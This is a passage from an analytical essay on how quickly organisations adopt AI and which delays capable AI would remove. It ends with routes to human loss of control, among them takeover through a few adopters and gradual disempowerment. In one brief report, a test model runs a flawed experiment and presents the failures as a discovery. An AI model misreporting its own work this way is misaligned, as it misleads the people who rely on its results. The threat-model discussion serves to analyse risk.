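*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates these hours from the midpoints of ranges that people choose, not from timed use. Someone who used AI for 15 minutes to an hour on each of five workdays used it for 1.25 to 5 hours in total. The paper counts this as about 3.1 hours, or 8% of a 40-hour week.

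If users work about as many hours as everyone else, dividing 6.3% by 39.2% gives the share of working time in which a typical user uses AI. That comes to roughly six and a half hours in a 40-hour week, and it saves them a little over two hours. The executives in the four-country survey used AI less, for 1.5 hours a week on average.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call the use of generative AI at work "widespread but shallow". They showed people the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they did with AI. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. AI use did not exceed 70% for any task.

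AI companies can also study their users' conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations by the kind of work they seem to be for and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. Such logs record what people did, which is better evidence than what they remember doing. But when Bick and colleagues compared their own task figures with those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the correlation between any two of the four sets was below 0.4.

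They attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about users' occupations. The software that sorts the chats has their text but usually not the user's occupation. If a claims handler asks AI to tidy a letter refusing a claim, the work is claims handling, but the log shows editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats went into a category for editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs whose official description includes that task. Chat logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, so they can't give an adoption rate.

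Surveys of hours measure how long people spent *actively using* AI. This suits AI used as an assistant, but it leaves out work that AI does on its own. If a system settled every claim overnight without help, it would add nothing to the total. This gap will grow as AI does more work unaided, so the surveys would miss much of the handover that step 1 predicts.

### Against the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming argue that AI's economic impact depends on both how quickly and how intensively people adopt it. To compare its speed of adoption with that of computers and the internet, they count from the first mass-market product of each: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. By that measure, generative AI has spread faster than either. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale. Three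 and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45% said they used generative AI on the job.

The starting dates are debatable. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang 2026) dates the first mass-market PCs to 1977, which makes the PC's spread look even slower. Dating AI from the machine learning that banks and retailers used long before ChatGPT would make AI's spread look slower.

A more serious objection to the comparison is that the technologies weren't equally easy to start using. Somebody had to buy an expensive PC, unpack it and learn to use it, whereas ChatGPT was free and people could open it on equipment they already owned. It spread quickly partly because the PC and the internet already had. Adoption figures from the early years therefore measure how easy AI was to try, though the speed is still real, since AI that replaces office workers will use the same equipment.

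Generative AI may have reached more people sooner than computers did, but for fewer hours of their work. A bookkeeper who got a spreadsheet in 1985 might have spent every afternoon in it, whereas generative AI helps with about one work hour in sixteen. This comparison is a plausible guess, because the early figures on computer use counted people rather than hours. Hours matter more than the number of users for step 1, which is about how much work organisations hand over.

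### Fast and slow users

Programmers and AI companies are far ahead of everyone else in adopting AI. *moving faster than policy* (heeki) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's software, and that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic has early access to its own models, keen staff and an interest in advertising the result, so this is close to the fastest adoption possible. The change in programming goes well beyond AI companies, though. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), a workplace consultant says that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

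In Ramp's data, the information industry, which includes software and publishing, has led in AI adoption since 2023, with finance and insurance close behind. Construction is near the bottom, and hotels and restaurants are last. An industry's rank can depend on the measure. Health care, for example, comes behind manufacturing and retail in Ramp's index but slightly ahead of the average firm in the Census survey. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

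Finance is the most telling case because it includes businesses much like the insurer in the earlier examples. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports on 196 British financial firms. Of these, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, and 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. But most of the agents only made recommendations, and just 2% of firms had given any agent broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

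A claims handler's job is mostly approving and paying claims, so an industry can be close to full adoption by the usual measure while the handover in step 1 has barely begun.

### Effects so far

Most firms report that AI has changed little. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of sales per employee. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that, in the Census survey, 66% of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and 2% said it had reduced their number of jobs.

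The executives expected slightly larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, by contrast, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These forecasts deserve some weight, because executives know their own budgets. TechInformed describes a study from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But a firm can predict whether it will buy an existing product in the next six months much more easily than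 it can predict what it will do with a product nobody has built yet.

National job figures are also weak evidence of how far AI has spread. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs created and lost in the United States up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no link to how exposed an industry was to language models. In their economic model, the hours that firms pay for fall by 4.6% if all firms adopt an efficient technology at once. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only 0.25% and then recover, because firms have time to expand and new products arrive. The job figures would therefore look almost the same whether adoption was slow or the technology had no effect.

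In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas reviews studies of particular tasks that find gains ranging from modest to more than 50%. National productivity statistics don't yet show a convincing effect. The J-curve could explain part of that gap. The small number of hours saved could also explain part of it, because a tool that saves 2.2% of working time can't raise output per hour by much more than 2%, even if workers spend every minute saved on equally useful work.

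### Delay or missing capability?

Low use could mean that firms are slow, or that AI isn't yet good enough to use. The difference decides what the figures say about step 1, and a little algebra shows why they can't settle it alone. Let C be the share of work that AI could do acceptably for less than people cost, and let A be the share of *that* work which organisations have handed over. The share of work that AI actually does is then

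H = C × A

Suppose organisations have handed 2% of their work to AI. If 2% is all they could sensibly hand over, adoption is complete. If they could sensibly hand over 40%, they have done only 5% of what they could and are missing nearly all the savings. An objector who points to the low share of work done by AI assumes the second case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel leans towards the first and regards "diffusion" as an excuse for missing capability.

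To separate the two, someone has to estimate C without looking at adoption, by giving AI whole pieces of real work. Researchers at Epoch AI did this with their own jobs. Their October 2026 test gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results against the standard they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

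Hong and colleagues count that score as a fail, not as two thirds of the way to automation, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. Catching the mistake would have required someone who already knew the work.

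Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capability index. None met the standard for employees.

A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the finished work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when the three newest models scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that a quick look at the work can mislead. GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D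 model that the picture didn't show.

These tests are limited, because Epoch AI's staff do unusual work and a freelance project is more self-contained than a job. But both suggest that C is still small for whole pieces of professional work done without help. One Useful Thing's admiring *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* partly agrees. It rates the newest Claude "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most real jobs.

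So the condition in step 1 isn't yet met, and missing capability explains much, but not all, of the low use. The clearest sign of delay is the variation that Bick and colleagues found within tasks. Some people use AI and others don't, even though they do much the same work and have access to much the same AI. Some of the non-users may have harder cases or stricter bosses. But people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. It looks as though some people have made the effort to learn to use AI and others haven't.

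Clerical work scores high on researchers' measures of how well tasks suit AI, but clerical workers use AI less than those scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills or face compliance and privacy rules. More capable AI would not remove a privacy rule, though it might make the technical skills unnecessary.

Firms' own explanations are harder to classify. Мінфін's *Український бізнес масово переходить на ШІ* (2026) reports on a National Bank of Ukraine survey of 658 businesses in August 2026, in which 23.4% used AI, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Managers named the need to train staff and a shortage of ready-made products and expert support as the main obstacles, and 34% worried about data security. Training looks like a complementary investment, and so a cause of delay. But staff need much less training to work with a capable colleague than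 with a tool that is hard to get good results from, so the need for training may partly reflect the limits of current AI.

Liability is just as ambiguous. A consultant told Peck that anyone who might be liable for an AI system's mistakes "is just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, fear that an agent will spend a customer's money on something the customer didn't want. Some of that fear would fade if agents almost never did so. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic blames "the natural resistance to change within organizations" for slowing its growth. It may be right, but a company has an incentive to fault its customers rather than its product.

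The clearest evidence comes from work that AI has only just become able to do, because any delay in adoption there can't be due to a lack of capability. In one small example, Epoch AI's staff dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch has already partly automated that step. Programming is a much bigger example, and adoption there has been quick. However, Epoch's staff and programmers are unusually comfortable with AI, and a hospital's billing office might take years to make the same decision.

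### Why today's trend is a poor guide

If we fit the logistic curve from studies of past technologies to the current figures and assume a ceiling of 100%, we get the following speeds.

| Measure | From | To | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US firms using AI | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 | 9 |
| US workers using generative AI for their job | 33.3%, third quarter of 2024 | 45.2%, second quarter of 2026 | 0.29 | 15 |
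| US work hours in which generative AI helps | 4.1%, third quarter of 2024 | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 | 0.26 | 17 |

Firms are adopting AI about as fast as Pennsylvania's farmers adopted hybrid corn. The share of work hours in which AI helps is growing about half as fast, and if it kept to its curve, it would reach 50% by about the end of 2036. An objector could add that helping with work is much less than taking it over, so AI must be even further from taking over that much work.

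The calculation is correct, but it describes the spread of assistants whose work people have to check. Step 1 is about systems that can do the whole job for less money. Griliches's and Mansfield's results suggest that such systems would spread faster because the gain is larger. An assistant that saves its user two hours a week is worth about 5% of a salary, while a system that does the whole job is worth nearly the full salary, minus its cost.

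Use of AI can also jump when its reliability passes a threshold. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes 20 steps, and AI gets each one right independently 97% of the time. It then gets the whole claim right only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so somebody has to check every claim. If accuracy per step rises by less than three percentage points, to 99.9%, AI gets 98% of claims right and the insurer can check just a sample. Adoption figures from before that improvement would not have shown how quickly insurers would respond to it.

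The trend could also mislead in the other direction, by understating how long adoption will take. The people using AI now are those who found it easiest to adopt, and the firms yet to adopt it include those with the worst records, the strictest regulators and the least interest. An insurer risks little by letting AI draft a letter, but letting it refuse claims exposes the company to lawsuits. If British financial firms still won't let AI make such decisions once a system has done well in fair trials, the delay will be real, and today's surveys will have understated it.

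Some of what current figures measure will still matter when AI is more capable. Most large firms have an account with an AI supplier or could open one within days, and close to half of American workers have some practice using AI. The hybrid-seed companies had to build up that kind of supply and familiarity one district at a time. The figures are much weaker evidence of how long an organisation waits once a machine can do the whole job, because very few organisations have faced that choice so far.

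## Working out which delays would remain

Suppose a supplier sells an AI system that can do a claims handler's whole job. It has done well in fair trials, and it costs less than staff even including set-up. Before an insurer can use it, somebody may still have to build a product around it, train staff, pass on unwritten knowledge, redesign the company, check the system's work and satisfy regulators. Manufacturers also have to make enough chips and, for manual jobs, enough robots, and staff or managers may resist. AI that can do most jobs might remove, shorten or have no effect on each of these delays.

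Present-day figures may not show which delays would remain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that finding out may require watching far more capable systems run into the obstacles. Until then, the only method is to examine what causes each delay.

### AI as a new employee

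Firms already know how to take on a worker who can do a whole job, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his answer to the objection on this. He points out that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and says that AI with the same abilities could do the same.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes and takes the argument further. He expects humanlike AI to be much easier to bring into a company than a person, because it could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is risky because a firm can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Adding a second copy of a system that has already done the job well is much less risky.

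Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment notes that such systems are usually called "drop-in remote workers". If they existed, the comparison with electric motors would be much weaker. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved almost nothing until they rearranged the building. An insurer that gave an AI system a claims handler's phone line and caseload would save most of the handler's salary straight away, without having to redesign the company first. Redesigning it might save more.

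AT&T's trouble with telephone switches also seems unlikely to recur with AI that can do the whole job. AT&T had to find other ways to do the operators' side tasks because the switches didn't do them, but the AI would.

*Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* (Gwern, 2024) describes the opposite situation, in which AI is intelligent enough but doesn't fit into the way people work. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could give the task to someone who worked for free, remembered nothing from one day to the next and communicated only by email. If they couldn't, a lack of intelligence isn't the problem. Gwern valued one short essay, on why cats bite people who are stroking them, at about $100, but got at most a few dollars' worth of help with it from the AI models of 2024. Those models could probably have written it if they had been able to search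 Gwern's notes, imitate the style and edit the website directly.

The models lacked memory and access, and a system without them can't do a whole job. Their limited use therefore doesn't prove that capable AI can go unused for years, though an objector could take it that way. Gwern expects AI to seem of little use to a given worker until, quite suddenly, it can replace that worker.

The comparison with immigrants also has weaknesses. Byrnes chose immigrants who are unusually easy to employ. A foreign programmer may start work right away, but a foreign surgeon usually has to repeat years of hospital training before operating in the United States. Immigration also adds only around 1% a year to the workforce of a typical rich country, so it is weak evidence of how fast an economy could absorb enough AI to do half its work. And unlike an AI, an immigrant can sign a contract, be sued and go to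 prison. The comparison works best against delays that come from not knowing how to use a new thing, and worst against legal delays.

### Building the product and deciding what it should do

*AGI is not a milestone* holds that even after AI passes some agreed threshold of ability, it will need many complementary innovations before it spreads, and that those innovations spread at human speed. Software is an example. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app. But a social media site's recommendation system can still need about a million lines of code besides the AI model. They therefore doubt that AI will do everything "out of the box".

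Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this delay would be easy to remove, even though AI that could do programmers' jobs would write those million lines. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, compares software work to a sandwich, with writing the code in the middle, deciding what to build at one end, and testing the software and answering for it at the other. They argue that AI has reduced the work in the middle but left the two ends largely alone. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software.

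These figures give a rough idea of how much the ends matter. Suppose writing code used to take a share f of the work behind each release, and agents now do that share eight times as fast. Then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/8) = 1.3

and f is about 0.26. If agents wrote code instantly, releases would still rise by only 36% over the old level. But if AI also halved the time that people spend on deciding and delivering, releases would rise to two and a half times the old level. (Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, so the result is only a guide.) Nearly three quarters of the work is in the ends, so the dispute is about whether AI could do that part.

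Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI alone won't overcome the difficulty of specifying software, which means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. They cite Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago that part of the difficulty of software is essential, because working out what a program should do is hard in itself.

Brooks's point is sound, but AI may still be able to do a task that is hard in itself. A good engineer specifies a system by asking the client questions and noticing when the answers conflict. AI that can do most jobs can presumably do this too, unless software engineering isn't one of those jobs. But the insurer's directors, as the client, would still have to say whether they would rather pay doubtful claims quickly or fight them, because even a perfect engineer can't tell them what they want. Decisions like that might take a board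 several months, but they seem unlikely to take decades.

### Training and unwritten rules

Alexander expects AI to handle much of its own adoption. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software to use personal computers. If an AI system could do all those jobs, it could start connecting itself to the company's records the day after the company signed a contract, and it could also plan the training of the remaining staff.

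Managing a capable assistant still takes some skill. Gwern notes that some agencies make clients take a short course in using an executive assistant before assigning one. But a short course is a small delay compared with the decades managers spent learning what motors were good for.

Unwritten knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Patel gives one of the best accounts of it, even though he expects rapid adoption. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and judging whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train an AI system to solve. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, a worker does a hundred such tasks a day, and building a training process for each would be impractical.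 People are valuable because they learn from a few words of correction. Patel thinks it will be another five to ten years before AI can learn on the job as well as people do.

The antecedent of step 1 assumes that AI has reached that point. The remaining delay is the time it takes to learn how each organisation works, perhaps firm by firm, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But AI systems can do this learning at many firms at once because they can be copied, unlike the engineers who converted AT&T's exchanges. If a system needs six months to learn one insurer's unwritten rules, copies of it at 500 insurers could all finish in the same six months, without any insurer seeing another's files.

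The people who know the rules are the ones whose jobs are at stake. A claims handler who has noticed that a certain garage pads its estimates has little reason to tell the system that will replace her. The system could work this out from old files and recorded calls if the insurer kept them. If the insurer has already dismissed the handler, the insurer may have to learn about the garage again at its own expense.

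### Proving that AI is safe

Epic's sepsis prediction tool relied on whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics. A system that could do a doctor's job would probably avoid that mistake, but hospitals would still need to check whether it made others, and greater ability does little to speed up that checking.

Suppose hospitals will accept a system only if it makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 suspected cases of sepsis. To be 95% sure of that, they would have to watch it handle about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That would take ten years at a hospital that sees 3,000 suspected cases a year, but only about five weeks if a hundred such hospitals pooled their results. Pooling makes sense because every hospital is testing the same system, which wouldn't be true of a hundred different doctors. Strictly, though, a major update would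 require a new count, so rapid improvement could prolong the wait.

For most insurance claims, the insurer can get proof much sooner because mistakes are common and cost only money. If an AI system gets 2% of claims wrong, a trial of 10,000 claims will measure the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A large insurer might finish such a trial in weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main example of slow, careful testing is the self-driving car, which took developers more than two decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander helped write in reply to their essay, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because AI learned much less from each hour of driving than people do. The project sees no reason why future AI should share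 that weakness.

That seems right about learning, but a driver also has to win other people's trust. Regulators have good reason to demand more proof from a company than from a teenager, because a flaw in the company's software is in every car it runs, while a teenager who drives badly endangers only the people near one car. Alexander estimates the regulatory delay for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at about five years. If his estimate is about right, AI that could learn driving as quickly as a teenager would cut the two decades to perhaps five years.

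### Who answers for mistakes

Even if developers one day remove the technical reasons for having people check AI's work, Narayanan and Kapoor say that society could still choose to hold people responsible for it through law and professional norms. They expect the software engineer of the future to resemble a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The software developer Simon Willison says that supervising coding agents already leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

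A rule of this kind can preserve many jobs or very few, depending on what it requires. If a handler works 1,800 hours a year and settles 1,000 claims, each claim takes 1.8 hours on average.

| What the law requires for each claim | Claims one person can approve in a year | Share of handlers' jobs that go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ten-minute check and a signature | 10,800 | 91% |
| An hour's fresh review of the evidence | 1,800 | 44% |

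Insurers would save a lot of money by cutting the hour to ten minutes, so the rule would delay the handover only if someone enforced it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard cases of badly supervised agents deleting databases as rare exceptions, and think reports of them spread because the behaviour is shocking. But they admit that nobody has good data on how often people supervise AI poorly in high-stakes work, so their confidence is hard to assess.

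### Regulators and legislators

If the diffusion gap lasts more than ten years, Alexander thinks regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He expects the regulatory barriers to fall in stages. AI would first enter jobs that need no government approval, and its record there would help it win approval elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful that good results will lead institutions to change. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous cost of failing to modernise is now apparent. Better equipment has existed for decades, so a lack of capability can't explain the delay. They argue that people's habits change slowly but predictably, whereas nobody can say when an institution will reform.

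The example supports their broader claim that many limits on AI are external, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. AI could draft an application for approval overnight, but a regulator's six-month consultation would still take six months. A legislature could also ban AI from refusing claims and never lift the ban. Sarma and colleagues list labour opposition and public backlash among the things that could slow adoption, and both could grow as AI becomes able to take more jobs. Regulation is therefore the delay that capable AI is least likely to remove and might lengthen.

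The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could help its owners influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That may be true, but it assumes AI far more capable than one that can do a claims handler's job. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Chips and robots

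Every AI worker needs chips and electricity. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. He says this could slow progress in AI, but it would also limit how many copies of a finished system anyone could run.

Suppose that when AI first becomes able to do office work, the available chips can run 10 million AI workers, but doing half of the world's office work would take 500 million. If capacity doubles every year, the fiftyfold increase takes 5.6 years. If developers also halve each year the computing power that an AI worker needs, it takes 2.8 years. Starting from 100 million AI workers cuts these times to 2.3 and 1.2 years. These inputs are invented, but the shortage would last for decades only if capacity grew very slowly.

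A shortage would also raise prices. Suppliers would sell first to firms that wanted to replace lawyers who charge $1,000 an hour, and only later to insurers that pay claims handlers about $40 an hour. Until then, AI would not be cheaper than a claims handler, so the antecedent would not yet be true for that job, and the delay would not show that insurers were slow to act.

Automating manual work requires robots as well as chips. Patel regards robotics as mainly a software problem, because people with very little training can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely. An AI that learned as fast as those people could do the same. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories, but it thinks AI would help to overcome them.

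Even with perfect software, the robots would still have to be manufactured. Suppose robots are to replace 100 million manual workers, and one robot working 140 hours a week does as much as three and a half people. That takes about 29 million robots. If manufacturers make 1 million in the first year and double their output annually, they will have made enough in just under five years. If output grows by 30% a year, they need between eight and nine years, and longer once early robots start to wear out. Manual jobs make up a large part of "most jobs", so automating most jobs could take this long even if every office adopted AI immediately.

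### Who sets the pace inside an organisation

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the wrong adopters, because the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads, whatever the most cautious ones do. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect it and send doctors on courses. Meanwhile, doctors began asking ChatGPT about their treatment plans, mostly without involving the hospital. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

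Errors don't always stop people from using AI, either. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours. Its owners briefly withdrew it, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that figures for doctors' use of AI combine very different uses. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures come from surveys that asked different questions, which may explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a second opinion is a sensible use of even unreliable AI, because it can catch a mistake while the doctor still makes the decision.

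Both sides have a point. People readily adopt AI that helps them with their jobs, and a hospital committee can do little to slow them. But while a doctor can consult a chatbot in secret, only her employer can decide to give it her job, and the doctors who use chatbots may oppose that decision. Individuals who bypass their institutions can therefore make a society depend on AI's advice fairly quickly, but the handover of jobs in step 1 still requires the institutions to act.

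Gwern gives examples of how staff can block that handover. An employee's career may depend on certain data staying unread, or a department may be defending its territory. More capable AI would not change these motives, but ordinary turnover limits how long they matter. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which has the same result as layoffs within a few years. If 15% of an insurer's handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, half will be gone in a little over four years.

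Managers may be less of an obstacle than the objection assumes. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. The survey result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that managers would wait decades to use a system that worked.

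### How much of a long delay would go

These judgements can be set against the delay of twenty to thirty years that electric motors and city telephone exchanges supported.

| Source of delay | Effect of AI that can do most jobs | What then sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building products | Mostly removes it | The client's own decisions |
| Training staff | Mostly removes it | How many staff remain |
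| Unwritten knowledge | Shortens it | Records, and staff who are willing to explain |
| Redesigning the organisation | Shortens it, and often lets firms postpone it | Ties with customers and other firms |
| Checking and liability | Shortens it where mistakes are cheap | The number of cases needed for proof, and the law |
| Regulation | Leaves it | Officials and legislators |
| Computing capacity | Shortens it somewhat | Production of chips and electricity |
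| Machinery and robots | Shortens it | Factory output |
| Resistance | Leaves most of it | Turnover, owners and competitors |

Suppose a delay would last 25 years, and AI does some of the work behind it five times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 50% of the delay, 15 years remain. If it speeds up 70%, 11 years remain, and at 90%, seven years remain. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, seven and a half years would remain in the 70% case.

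Nobody has measured the share that AI could speed up. It is probably high for an insurer's back office and low for a hospital. The calculation also assumes that delays happen one after another. Where they overlap, as when an insurer trains its system while a regulator considers the application, only the longest one counts.

### If no old firm ever adopts

All of this assumes that existing organisations eventually hand over the work. Suppose instead that every existing insurer refuses forever and the only adopters are new firms that AI runs from the start. Gwern thinks major technologies often spread roughly this way, with new organisations replacing old ones that decline over decades.

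How long it takes depends on how fast the entrants grow compared with everyone else. If they begin with 1% of the market, the ratio of their share to the rest is 1 to 99, and they have half the market when the ratio reaches 1. If the ratio grows by 50% a year, the time t comes from

1.5ᵗ = 99

so t = ln 99 / ln 1.5, or about 11.3 years.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years to reach half |
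| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 25 |
| 50% | 7% | 37% | 11.3 |
| 100% | 24% | 91% | 6.6 |

On a logistic curve, growth of 50% a year means a speed of about 0.41, which is between the speeds at which farmers in Tennessee and Pennsylvania adopted hybrid corn.

An entrant's growth would depend largely on price. Suppose a $1,000 car insurance policy covers $700 in claims, $250 in staff and running costs, and $50 in profit. If AI cuts staff and running costs to $50, an entrant can sell the same policy for $800 and make the same profit. Many drivers would switch to save $200. If they saved only $20, most would probably not bother, and the 20% row would be more realistic.

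Licensing would slow the entrants before they reached even 1%. An American insurer needs permission from each state where it sells policies. AI could prepare all fifty applications at once, but the state regulators would still take as long to read them.

Capital matters more later. Insurers have to hold money in reserve in case claims are unexpectedly high. Suppose the whole market is worth $300 billion a year in premiums, and regulators require $1 of capital for every $3 of premiums. If the ratio of entrants' market share to incumbents' grows by 50% a year, entrants go from 37% to 47% of the market between years 10 and 11. They would have to raise about $10 billion that year. Investors might well provide it to firms with such a cost advantage, though probably not to firms with only a year's record.

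Customers' trust could set a firmer limit. A driver can compare prices in minutes, but finds out whether an insurer pays fairly only after a crash. If 15% of drivers change insurer each year, entrants can't gain more than 15 percentage points of the market in a year. The fastest case in the table would then be impossible, because it has entrants gaining 17 points in year 7. In the middle case, they would have to win about two thirds of all drivers who switch, even if none of their own customers left.

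Investors can get around some of these limits by buying an existing firm, with its licences and customers, and rebuilding it around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe investors who plan to do this with dental and accounting practices, though they warn that it may turn out to be hype. Old insurers that were losing customers would also have good reason to copy the entrants, so assuming that none of them ever adopts AI probably makes the handover look slower than it would be.

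This kind of competition needs a market that new firms can enter. It supports the AI Futures Project's claim about bold adopters in insurance, accounting or software. But nobody can open a rival court or finance ministry, and an air traffic control service with old equipment doesn't lose its airspace to a more modern one.

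## Checking whether loss of control needs wide adoption

If insurers, hospitals and courts kept people in their jobs for another thirty years, the objection would be right about step 1 of the sample argument. But the delay would protect people only if the danger came from AI in ordinary workplaces, and not everyone who fears a loss of control thinks it does.

| Route to losing control | Who must adopt AI | How much | Effect of slow adoption by ordinary organisations |
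| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | Employers, governments, and people in their private lives | Most work and many decisions | Delays most of it |
| Takeover through a few adopters | AI companies, government and the armed forces | Heavy use by a small number of people | Small, unless AI companies run short of money or data |
| A self-sufficient AI population | Chipmakers, power companies, mines and robot makers | All the work in that supply chain | Small, though slow construction delays it |

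### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these institutions can't function without people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. AI could remove that reason in roughly these steps:

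1. AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in most work, and competing firms switch to it.
2. Income that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the AI. Labour now receives about 60% of America's national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms mostly produce what ordinary people want. As people's share of spending falls, firms have less reason to do so.
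3. Governments collect their taxes from AI businesses and use AI in place of officials, police and soldiers. They no longer need a productive and cooperative population, and there are fewer people in uniform who could refuse an order.
4. AI produces more of what people read, watch and believe. Harmful ideologies used to have a natural limit, because they ruined the communities that held them. Ideas that spread among AI systems don't have that limit.
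5. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to reverse. Companies use their wealth to influence the law. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, those people depend on the state, which no longer depends on them.

This can happen even if every AI system obeys people. People might stay rich while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

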